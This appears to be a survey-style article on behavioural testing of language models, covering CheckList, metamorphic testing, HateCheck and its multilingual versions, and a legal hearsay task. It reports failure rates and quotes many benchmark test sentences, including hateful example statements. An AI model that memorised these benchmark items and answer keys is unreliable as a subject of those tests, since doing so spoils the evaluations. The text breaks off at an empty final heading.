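# Behavioural testing of language models and its adaptation to specialised domains

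## Behavioural testing and the CheckList method

Behavioural testing evaluates a language model by its outputs alone. The tester writes or alters short inputs for a particular purpose, runs the model on them and compares the results with an expectation set beforehand. For example, a model that sorts customer reviews into positive, negative and neutral should not label "The food is not poor" as negative, and its label for a review should stay the same when the tester replaces one city's name with another's. Such tests do not depend on how the model works inside, so they suit both small research models and commercial systems that outsiders can reach only over the internet.

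Behavioural testing comes from software engineering. Its best-known form for language models is CheckList, a method and free software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. They proposed it as a complement to measuring a model's accuracy on questions with known answers, which most researchers relied on at the time.

### Held-out accuracy and its limits

To measure accuracy, a developer collects examples of a task with the right answers and divides them into three parts. The model learns from the largest part. The developer uses the second to adjust settings and withholds the third, the test set, until the end. The share of test examples the model gets right is its held-out accuracy. The procedure takes little effort, is repeatable, allows a public ranking of models, and exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples.

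Testing on held-out data does not protect against flaws that the training and test sets share. Both sets usually come from the same collection, so the same patterns are too common in both. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models had learned the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. In MNLI, a standard training collection for the task, 2,158 examples support this shortcut and only 261 contradict it, so a model that uses it loses very little accuracy.

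McCoy and his co-authors then built 30,000 new sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. BERT, a Google model that was then among the best available, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for three versions of the shortcut, where guessing would have given 50%. When the hypothesis exchanged subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), BERT got none right. The new sentences are artificial. After further training that included pairs of the same kinds, BERT answered practically all of them correctly, which points to the training collection as the main cause of the weakness. A test set from the same collection could hardly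 have revealed it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also object, on more practical grounds, that accuracy is a single number for the whole test set. A developer who learns that a model is right 92% of the time still does not know where its errors are or what to fix.

More recent models are also harder to test because they learn from so much public text that it may include the test questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists this contamination alongside wrong answer keys, selective reporting by companies, and large shifts in score when a question is paraphrased or the names in an arithmetic problem are changed. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how small changes to prompts affect scores on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check,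 such as a minimum number of words. They produced nine close variants of each prompt by rewording it, adding a harmless extra instruction or slightly changing the requirement. A model succeeded on a prompt only if it passed all ten versions. OpenAI's GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% when it had to pass all ten versions.

That drop could occur even if the variants were no harder than the originals, because a model that passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9% would pass ten in a row only about 66% of the time. Still, for about one prompt in five, GPT-5 failed at least one of ten nearly identical requests, and the ordinary benchmark had counted most of those prompts as passes.

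### Black-box testing and the oracle problem

Software engineers have long supplemented overall measures of quality with small, targeted checks. A unit test runs one function of a program on an input whose correct result the programmer knows. In black-box (or behavioural) testing, the tester supplies inputs and examines outputs without looking at the code. Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed from this tradition because developers rarely build a language model one component at a time, which leaves no separate parts to test, and because companies often sell access to a model without disclosing its structure or training data.

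Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, which engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. The simplest oracle is a list of correct answers. The test oracle problem arises when no list or precise specification exists, so a person has to inspect the outputs one by one, and the labour limits how much testing anyone can do. Barr and his co-authors describe this as a bottleneck, noting that researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the production of test inputs but had paid much less attention to checking the outputs.

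The problem is acute for language models. Input text is abundant, but someone has to label it. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that many teams now build on a ready-made model without collecting training data, so they usually have no labelled data for testing either. Labels may also be hard to define. A request for a summary or for advice has many acceptable answers, and Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, argue that correctness in such tasks depends on context and is partly subjective. Comparing outputs with a single reference answer would then reject good ones.

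### Metamorphic relations

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test a program without knowing the right answer. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester runs the program once in each direction, and if the two distances differ, at least one of them is wrong.

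A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the standard definition. Let f be the program and let x₁, …, xₙ be two or more inputs. The relation is an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here Rᵢ is a relation among the inputs and Rₒ is a relation among the outputs. The tester transforms a source input x₁ into a follow-up input x₂, runs the program on both, and reports a failure if Rᵢ holds but Rₒ does not. In the network example, Rᵢ holds when x₂ is the same query as x₁ with the endpoints swapped, and Rₒ holds when the two distances are equal.

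The output relation need not be equality. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a search engine, where adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. In their test, adding "testing" to a search for "metamorphic" reduced the results from about 4.2 million to 8,380, as the rule requires. For language models, Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, found that the existing literature used only three kinds of output relation: the two outputs must fall in the same class, be similar beyond some threshold, or follow a given order, such as one text receiving a higher sentiment score than another.

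Checking a metamorphic relation is a weaker test than checking against an answer key, because two outputs can agree and both be wrong. A path program that returned a distance of zero for every query would pass the exchange test each time. A violation proves a fault only if the relation holds for the inputs in question. Chen and colleagues note that the exchange test does not apply when links have a direction, as in a city with one-way streets. A tester who overlooked this would raise a false alarm, reporting a fault in a correct program because the expectation was wrong. Knowledge of the subject is the only safeguard, and the 1998 paper already states that the technique generally requires it.

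The same reasoning applies to language. Cho and colleagues paraphrased a pair of sentences for the inference task. GPT-4 answered "neutral" (no clear logical relation) to the original and "entailment" (the hypothesis follows) to the paraphrase. Since a paraphrase should not change the answer, one of the two had to be wrong, which was clear without a label. They collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models. On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests.

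The researchers then examined 937 of the violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. The rest included paraphrases that had changed the meaning and pairs of answers that were worded differently but were both acceptable. Terragni considers this rate of false alarms acceptable because the tester writes a relation once and can then apply it to any number of unlabelled texts. It is less acceptable in fields where only a specialist can tell a real fault from a false alarm, because nearly two in five violations are false alarms, and sorting them brings back a good part of the human labour that the method was meant to save.

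### The CheckList matrix

CheckList combines the unit test and the metamorphic relation in one grid. Each row is a capability, a skill that a group of tests targets, and each column is a type of test. The user writes one or more tests for each cell where the test type fits the capability and leaves the other cells empty. The result of a test is its failure rate, the share of cases in which the model does not meet the stated expectation.

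Ribeiro and colleagues suggest at least ten capabilities:

- vocabulary, including the effect of different parts of speech
- taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories)
- robustness to typing errors and irrelevant additions
- named entities, such as people and places
- fairness
- the order of events in time
- negation
- coreference, for example which person "she" refers to
- semantic roles, that is, who did what to whom
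- logic, such as consistency and symmetry

The three columns differ in what the tester must know. A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple cases with known correct answers that checks one behaviour. For negation in sentiment analysis, one case is "I didn't love the food", which the model should label negative. The tester writes each sentence and its answer together, so the oracle is a small answer key made for the test. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend MFTs for detecting models that use shortcuts to handle complicated inputs without mastering the underlying skill.

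An invariance test (INV) applies a perturbation, a deliberate change to an input, that should not change the model's output. The perturbation must be label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. For example, a tester replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet that asks an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, and expects the model to predict the same sentiment.

In a directional test (DIR), the perturbation should move the output in a stated direction or to a stated answer. For example, adding "You are lame" to the end of a tweet addressed to an airline must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. A test with a stated answer can be used when the model decides whether two questions are duplicates. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but if the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in only the second question,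 the correct answer becomes "not duplicates", whatever the model answered before.

Invariance and directional tests are both metamorphic relations, for which Ribeiro and his co-authors cite the survey by Segura and colleagues. Neither type needs labelled text, so a tester can run them on thousands of real messages. In the examples the paper uses to introduce the grid, Google's commercial sentiment model failed tests in all three columns, including 76.4% of the negation cases, 20.8% of the location changes and 34.6% of the negative additions.

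### Producing the cases

A few test sentences can easily miss a fault, since a model may handle "didn't" correctly but fail on "can't say I". The CheckList software therefore helps users generate many test cases from one idea, mainly through templates, which are sentences with slots. Given the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot, the program produces every combination. Five negations, five verbs and eight nouns would yield 200 sentences, all with the same correct label.

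The lists can come from the user or from the tool, which supplies common first and last names, cities, countries, and adjectives for nationality, religion, gender and sexuality. A language model can also suggest words. The user blanks out a position, as in "I really {mask} the flight", and RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, suggests words that fit, such as "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The suggestions can differ in sentiment, as "regret" does here, so the user has to sort them into positive, negative and neutral lists before using them. The tool can combine the suggestions with WordNet, a database of word meanings, to offer only synonyms that suit the sentence.

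Perturbations modify existing text. Ribeiro and his co-authors took unlabelled tweets about airlines and used software to swap neighbouring letters, exchange names of people and places, or append random web addresses. Code for a perturbation is harder to write than a single test sentence, but it can generate many cases from real text. Templates give the tester more control over what each case contains, but the sentences they produce may look little like what real users write.

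A person must still make the central judgement when using any of these aids. Someone must know that "regret" does not belong with "loved", and that changing "Cuba" to "Canada" does not affect a tweet's sentiment. Any fluent English speaker can make such judgements about airline complaints.

### The two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies to find out whether the method helps people other than its inventors. The first was at Microsoft, Ribeiro's employer, with the team responsible for the company's commercial sentiment analysis service. The service was a demanding case because the team already tested it on public benchmarks and on in-house collections for difficulties such as negation and emojis, and had repaired it over many rounds of customer complaints.

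The session lasted about five hours. The researchers explained CheckList without showing the tests they had prepared, and the team devised roughly 30 tests covering all the capabilities. About half were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split almost evenly between the other two types. The team had time to implement about 20 with the researchers' help. Some of the ideas were new to the researchers, such as hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou") and implicit negation ("I wish it was good"). The team also proposed capabilities missing from the list, such as handling sentiment that depends on an unstated expectation. For example, "There was no AC" is a complaint only because travellers expect air conditioning.

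The team reported many previously unknown bugs and said it would adopt the method. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the paper gives no count of the bugs and no comparison team spent the same five hours testing with its usual methods.

The second study makes that comparison on a smaller scale. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing a version of BERT trained to recognise duplicate questions. Only one had worked on that task before. The researchers split them into three groups of six. One group was told only to explore different capabilities, another received short descriptions of the CheckList capabilities, and the last received those descriptions plus the templates and word suggestions. Because time was short, everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. Participants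 rated the severity of each fault from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use). The averages per participant were as follows.

| | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests created | 5.8 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 3.4 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 ± 5.6 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 198.0 ± 96 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
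| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

Participants with the full set of aids wrote more than twice as many tests as the unaided group and found almost three times as many serious bugs. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again and arrived at nearly the same totals. The groups were small, with six people each, and the study provides no evidence about invariance or directional tests because nobody wrote any.

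Most of the gain in this study came from telling people which capabilities to test. The list of capabilities alone (middle column) raised the number of serious bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. Adding templates multiplied the cases per test by about forty but raised that number only to 6.2, a difference well within the spread of the results. Ribeiro and his co-authors do observe that people without templates sometimes tested the right concept but missed the fault because their test cases lacked variety.

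These experiments tested models from 2019 and 2020. The researchers queried commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. The research models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa that each performed a single task. The failure rates do not show what a current model can do, but the test types do not depend on any particular model.

The tests depend on the capabilities chosen, and the ten that CheckList lists are skills of everyday language. Ribeiro and colleagues call the list "a starting point" and leave users to add capabilities specific to their own task or domain. A hospital testing a model on clinical notes, or a law firm testing one on contracts, must therefore decide which skills matter, who can supply the correct answers for a minimum functionality test, and which changes of wording are irrelevant to a diagnosis or a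 legal claim. Results on airline tweets don't show how well the three types of test work under those conditions.

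## Minimum functionality tests and where their answers come from

A minimum functionality test compares a model's outputs with a small answer key. Suppose a test has n cases with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and let Aᵢ be the set of answers that the tester accepts for case i. For a model f,

failure rate = (number of cases in which f(xᵢ) is not in Aᵢ) / n

Aᵢ usually contains one answer but can contain several. Ribeiro and colleagues accept both "positive" and "neutral" for "The food is not poor", because calling food "not poor" isn't quite praise.

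A minimum functionality test is only as good as its expected answers. In specialised fields, testers have taken these answers from trained annotators, legal rules and patients' records.

### From a template to a test

A template can put the negation at the end, as in "{Opening} the {thing} would be {negative adjective}, but it wasn't." If the tester lists 2 openings ("I thought" and "I was sure"), 20 things (such as plane, food and seat) and 15 adjectives (such as awful, lousy and poor), the template produces 2 × 20 × 15 = 600 sentences. The tester writes 37 list entries and one answer, "positive or neutral", which applies to all 600.

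Because the expected answer is set for the whole template, one unsuitable word can make it wrong for many cases. "Cheap" can be a criticism, but "I thought the ticket would be cheap, but it wasn't" is a complaint. If "cheap" is in the list of adjectives, it produces 2 × 20 = 40 sentences whose expected answer may be wrong. A model that understood every sentence could then be wrongly marked as failing up to 6.7% of the cases.

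The number of cases can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A model that cannot interpret "but it wasn't" will fail most of the 600 sentences for the same reason, so all those failures reveal a single fault. A failure rate in the middle of the scale may also hide large differences between the words used to fill the template. In a reading comprehension test, Ribeiro and his co-authors told a version of BERT that one person was not a doctor and another was, then asked who the doctor was. When the doctor was a woman, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the doctor was a man, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%.

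### Negation in CheckList's sentiment tests

The sentiment tests in CheckList covered three commercial services and two research models trained on film reviews. The table gives the failure rates, in per cent, for some of the minimum functionality tests.

| What the test checks | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment words | "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
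| Negated negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated positive, with neutral words between | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Negated neutral | "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
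| Change over time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

The commercial services failed almost every case in which the negation came last or was separated from the word it negated. They handled plain sentiment words much better, so the difficulty was in combining those words with negation rather than in vocabulary.

Benchmark results had not revealed this problem in the research models. About 18% of the sentences in the film-review validation set contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. Even a developer who checked this subset rather than overall accuracy would have wrongly concluded that BERT could handle negation, because a sentence can contain a negation without its sentiment depending on it. For example, a model can correctly label "a delight you won't forget" as positive without using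 the word "won't". The correct labels for the template sentences do depend on the negation, and BERT failed 84.8% of the cases in which the negation came last.

The failure rates in the row for negated neutral sentences are weak evidence about how the models handle negation. BERT and RoBERTa had learned from reviews labelled only positive or negative, so Ribeiro and his co-authors counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Both models failed most neutral sentences even without negation, such as "The company is Australian" (94.6% for BERT and 81.8% for RoBERTa), so their failures on sentences like "This aircraft is not private" can't simply be attributed to the word "not". A tester can detect this kind of misattribution only by running a matching test without the feature under study.

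Newer models still make errors on negation, though researchers now test it with other material. Most of the models in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) were almost perfect on affirmative prompts, but all were significantly worse on the negated versions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy also differs greatly between negation with a prefix ("unlikely") and negation with "not" ("not likely"), even when the meaning is the same.

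Good negation cases are also hard to write. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used people and a language model to check its test items. The model and a majority of the human checkers both approved the grammar in 96% of 240 decisions, but both agreed that the negation applied to the whole statement, as intended, in only 77%. The items were everyday English sentences, and checking them required no specialist knowledge.

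### Building HateCheck

Correct answers are harder to set for hate speech because people disagree about what is hateful. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) is a suite of minimum functionality tests for English-language hate speech detection models. It defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people because they belong to one. The protected characteristics, including race, religion, sex, disability and sexual orientation, come from British, American and European Union law. Under this definition, "I will hurt you" is not hate speech because it does not target anyone as a member of a protected group.

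The team then drew up 59 candidate functionalities, meaning the behaviours that individual tests check. Some came from earlier research, including classifications of abuse and analyses of model errors. Others came from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations that monitor online hate, support its victims or represent communities that are often its targets. Few of the interviewees had a technical background, but they knew moderation systems from long practice, and most had been targets of online hate. When asked what content they had seen such systems get wrong, several said that the systems flag people who quote a hateful post in order to criticise it. This led to two tests of counter-speech, one with replies that quote hate and one with replies that refer to it.

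Röttger and his co-authors kept 29 of the 59 candidate functionalities. Each had to be testable with a single English text, which ruled out images and conversations, and had to allow cases with a clear correct label. Earlier researchers had named humour as an important challenge, but it failed the second condition because the literature and the interviewees did not agree on when a joke is hateful. One interviewee called it "a value judgment thing".

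Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones. The team built each harmless case to differ as little as possible from a hateful one. "I love immigrants", for example, is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants", so a model that reacts only to the word "immigrants" cannot get both right. They produced 3,495 cases by filling 460 templates with slurs or the names of seven groups, and wrote another 406 individually, for a total of 3,901.

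Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five people judging each case. The team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance given how often annotators use each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. HateCheck reached 0.93. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators confirmed the intended label. The team removed these and every other case from the same templates, because removing only the 22 would have left some groups less well covered than others. This left 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 were hateful and 1,165 were not.

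The kappa is high partly because the researchers left out disputed subjects before writing any cases and trained the annotators. The figure shows that the labels follow clearly from the definition, but not that the wider public accepts the definition.

### What the HateCheck tests found

Röttger and his co-authors tested two versions of BERT, trained on different collections of labelled tweets, and two commercial moderation services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee later ran the same English cases on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Their prompt included a definition of hate speech. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

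| Functionality | Correct label | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective | SiftNinja | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 100.0 |
| Hate using a slur | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 99.3 |
| Hate using a negated positive statement | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 | 91.0 |
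| Neutral statement naming a group | not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Reclaimed slur | not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 | 75.3 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 | 41.0 |
| Abuse of an individual | not hateful | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 | 58.5 |

A typical case of negated hate is "No Muslim deserves to die". Perspective and both versions of BERT wrongly flagged nearly all such sentences as hateful. SiftNinja was right on 96.2% of them, but only because it flags almost nothing, and it missed more than 95% of the direct threats. A tester therefore has to read the two negation tests together. Of their 273 cases, Perspective classified about 51% correctly and SiftNinja about 48%. Neither did better than a system that gives every sentence the same label, which would score 51% if the label were hateful and 49% if it were harmless.

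Perspective and the two versions of BERT were all right on at least 98% of harmless sentences containing profanity, but they did much worse on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves in a friendly or proud sense. Röttger and his co-authors infer that the models partly follow simple keyword rules, such as treating any slur as hateful.

The problem with negation had largely disappeared in GPT-3.5, but the model misclassified more than half of the counter-speech that quotes hate speech. Das and his co-authors call such errors unacceptable because they would penalise people who argue against hate speech.

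### Multilingual HateCheck and local answers

An English answer key cannot be reused unchanged for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and French, with 36,582 cases in all. For each language, one native speaker with experience of hate speech research or annotation wrote the cases, starting from the English sentences and adapting them freely.

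The team dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. They also had to rebuild the spelling tests. The English tests swap, delete or replace letters, as people do to evade filters. The Mandarin tests replace a character with one that sounds the same, split it into its components or write it in Pinyin, the romanised form. The Arabic tests include Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in chats. Simple templates needed extra slots in languages with grammatical gender and case. In German, for example, "der Jude" becomes "den Juden" when it is the object of the sentence. The protected groups also vary, and the Hindi suite, for instance, covers lower-caste people.

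Three annotators checked each case. At least two of them rejected the writer's label in 0.7% of the Italian cases and 21.2% of the French ones. Disputed cases had been removed from the English suite, but the team kept them all here because the language experts reviewed them and concluded that most of the objections came from annotators not following the guidelines. For example, annotators had often labelled abuse as hate speech when it did not target a protected group.

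That may be correct, but the people who wrote the answers also decided whether objections to them were valid. If one French case in five looks mislabelled to most native speakers who have read the guidelines, the written definition may differ from what many people mean by hate speech. The team did publish the annotators' labels, so users can filter out the disputed cases.

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) followed a stricter rule in *SEAHateCheck*, which covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They kept a case only if all three native-speaking annotators confirmed its label and nobody found it unnatural or dependent on missing context. Of 16,415 cases, 13,579 passed. Two local experts per country, with backgrounds in sociology and linguistics, chose the protected categories by consulting national legislation. The lists for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with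 HIV, while the Indonesian list leaves out disability.

They also tried to save labour by having a regional language model write new cases from examples. Native speakers checked a sample of 100 per language and judged that only 47% to 70% tested the intended functionality. A case that checks the wrong behaviour is of little use in a minimum functionality test, even if its label is correct. A stronger model might do better, but these results do not support leaving out the human check.

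### Newer models on the same cases

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran all 3,728 English HateCheck cases in September 2026 on four current models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models scored between 95.3% and 96.6% on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, which prevents a system from scoring well by always giving the same answer. By the same measure, Perspective's original result works out at about 69% and SiftNinja's at about 48%.

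Most of the early failures have therefore disappeared, but some remain. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. Hy4 Preview, for example, treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people. One of the BERT models similarly had 34.9% accuracy on template cases about women and at least 69% for every other group.

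Models have improved unevenly at recognising counter-speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama 3 misclassified 94% of the cases that quote hate to condemn it. MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 27 of 173, or about 16%. MiniMax's explanations for these errors described the text as a quotation but still criticised the derogatory words. In the Southeast Asian suite, counter-speech and negated hate were again the weakest areas. The best model in that suite, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores between 80 and 89 out of 100 in the four languages. The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that the model flags.

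All four models that Wang and Song tested gave the same wrong answer on 26 cases. In 24 of these, the sentence insults or threatens an individual or attacks a group outside the protected list, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these 24 cases as not hateful, but the models labelled them hateful. The annotators who checked Multilingual HateCheck had often made the same "mistake". On these cases, the models apply a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark does, and it is not obvious that the models are wrong.

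Wang and Song also repeated the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt. The definition lists national or ethnic origin but does not mention immigrants, whom the suite treats as a group defined by national origin. Hy4 Preview then missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. These count as errors under the answer key, although the model applied the definition literally and the key relies on an interpretation that the definition does not state.

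### A legal suite: the hearsay rule

In law, a written rule can supply the answers. The hearsay task in *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, has the form of a set of minimum functionality tests, although *LegalBench* presents it as a benchmark task. In United States federal courts, hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts generally do not admit it as evidence. To identify hearsay, lawyers ask whether there was a statement, whether the speaker made it out of court, and whether the party offering it wants to prove that it is true.

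The 94 test cases fall into five groups, or slices, each of which checks a different part of the rule.

| Slice | Cases | What decides the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hearsay | 29 | All three conditions hold for a spoken statement | hearsay |
| Non-verbal hearsay | 12 | Writing or a meaningful gesture counts as a statement | hearsay |
| Non-assertive conduct | 19 | The evidence contains no statement | not hearsay |
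| Statement made in court | 14 | The speaker was testifying in court | not hearsay |
| Not introduced to prove truth | 20 | The statement serves another purpose | not hearsay |

As in HateCheck, the cases include close contrasts. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites two of them. In the hearsay case, a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, and a party offers this to prove that he was. In the other, Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, and a party offers this to prove that Arthur knew English. This is not hearsay, because the remark proves that Arthur knew English whether or not Mary robbed the bank. A model that labels all reported speech as hearsay will get the second case wrong.

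Dividing the cases into slices shows a developer where the errors are. *Trace2Policy* (2026) gives accuracy by slice on 64 of the cases. For non-assertive conduct and statements made in court, accuracy was between 87% and 100% in every configuration. For non-verbal hearsay it dropped to 50% in one configuration, but that slice had only six cases, so the drop amounts to three errors. A template could produce hundreds of airline complaints in seconds, but legal situations of this kind take a lawyer's time, so there are few of them and the failure rates are imprecise.

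The effort required is still moderate. According to *LegalBench* (2022), the project's earlier prototype with 44 tasks, a legal professional could create a small new task within hours. Templates can also produce tests for some rules. The prototype has six tasks on diversity jurisdiction, the rule that lets federal courts hear certain disputes between citizens of different states. The outcome depends mainly on where the parties are citizens and how much money is at stake, so a program could vary the names, states and sums and work out each answer.

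The hearsay answers are clear partly because the task leaves out much of the law. *FramingQA* (2026), which reuses the 94 cases to study how the wording of a question affects a model's answer, acknowledges that many statements fall under exceptions in practice and describes the simplification as deliberate. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) discusses one of the 94 cases, in which the issue is whether Martin punched James and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when a police officer asked him if he had. Under the three-part test, the nod is hearsay because it is an out-of-court assertion used to prove that Martin threw the punch. But the full federal rule excludes a party's own statement from the definition of hearsay when the opposing side offers it as evidence, so the nod would not be hearsay if James sued Martin and offered it. A model that applied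 the full rule when the prompt called for only the three-part test could therefore give the better legal answer and be marked wrong.

### Taking answers from patients' records

In medicine, the correct answer to a test can come from what happened to a real patient, so experts do not have to agree on a rule. *ClinEdge* (2026) uses patient cases that experienced clinicians selected, each with a feature they expected to defeat a model that relies on familiar patterns. The correct answer is the documented course of the illness rather than the textbook answer. The study tested seven publicly available systems in 224 evaluations. In some multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, so asking a second system would not have given the user an independent opinion.

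These cases are not minimum functionality tests, because they are difficult by design and depend on medical images as well as text, so a wrong answer does not point to one missing skill. The clinicians also looked for cases likely to cause errors, so the failure rate does not indicate how often the systems would be wrong about ordinary patients. A medical record can settle what illness the patient had, but it is a weaker guide to what the doctor should have done, because it contains the result of only one course of treatment.

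### Cases without an agreed answer

All the suites with written answer keys exclude something to keep the answers clear. HateCheck leaves out humour, Multilingual HateCheck leaves out reclaimed slurs, and the hearsay task leaves out exceptions. These exclusions make sense because, when experts disagree about the correct answer, a prediction that differs from the key does not prove that the model has a fault. Simple, agreed cases are also a reasonable place to start, since a system that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful should be fixed before it is tested on irony.

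The excluded cases may be the ones on which users most need a reliable system. Content moderators need little help with direct threats, and lawyers rarely argue over textbook hearsay. The stricter the agreement rule, the more it favours easy cases. As models approach full marks on easy cases, the tests become less informative, and a growing share of the remaining errors comes from the answer key, as in the 24 shared errors about general abuse.

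Reclaimed slurs give some idea of how models perform when people disagree about the correct label. HateCheck contains 81 examples, each with a fixed label, and GPT-3.5 classified about three quarters of them correctly. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and the dataset keeps all their answers, including the disagreements. Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, four specialised moderation systems, and Perspective. None reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems that accept instructions changed their explanations more than their decisions.

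These models are older than the ones Wang and Song tested, so the results do not show how the best current systems would perform. The comparison is also imperfect because some of the moderation systems report only whether a text is unsafe. Chance and Chang had to count "unsafe" as "derogatory", although a system might flag a post for another reason. Still, the study shows that testers can assess disputed language if they keep the variation in human answers. Chance and Chang used both a single majority-style label and a continuous score that preserves some of the disagreement.

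Even with this method, the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group in question, because the same words from an outsider could be an insult. A moderation system often doesn't know whether the writer belongs to the group. Before labelling these posts, the tester must decide what the system may assume about the writer and whose judgement it should match. Different decisions can lead to different expected answers for the same sentences.

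## Invariance tests and their false alarms

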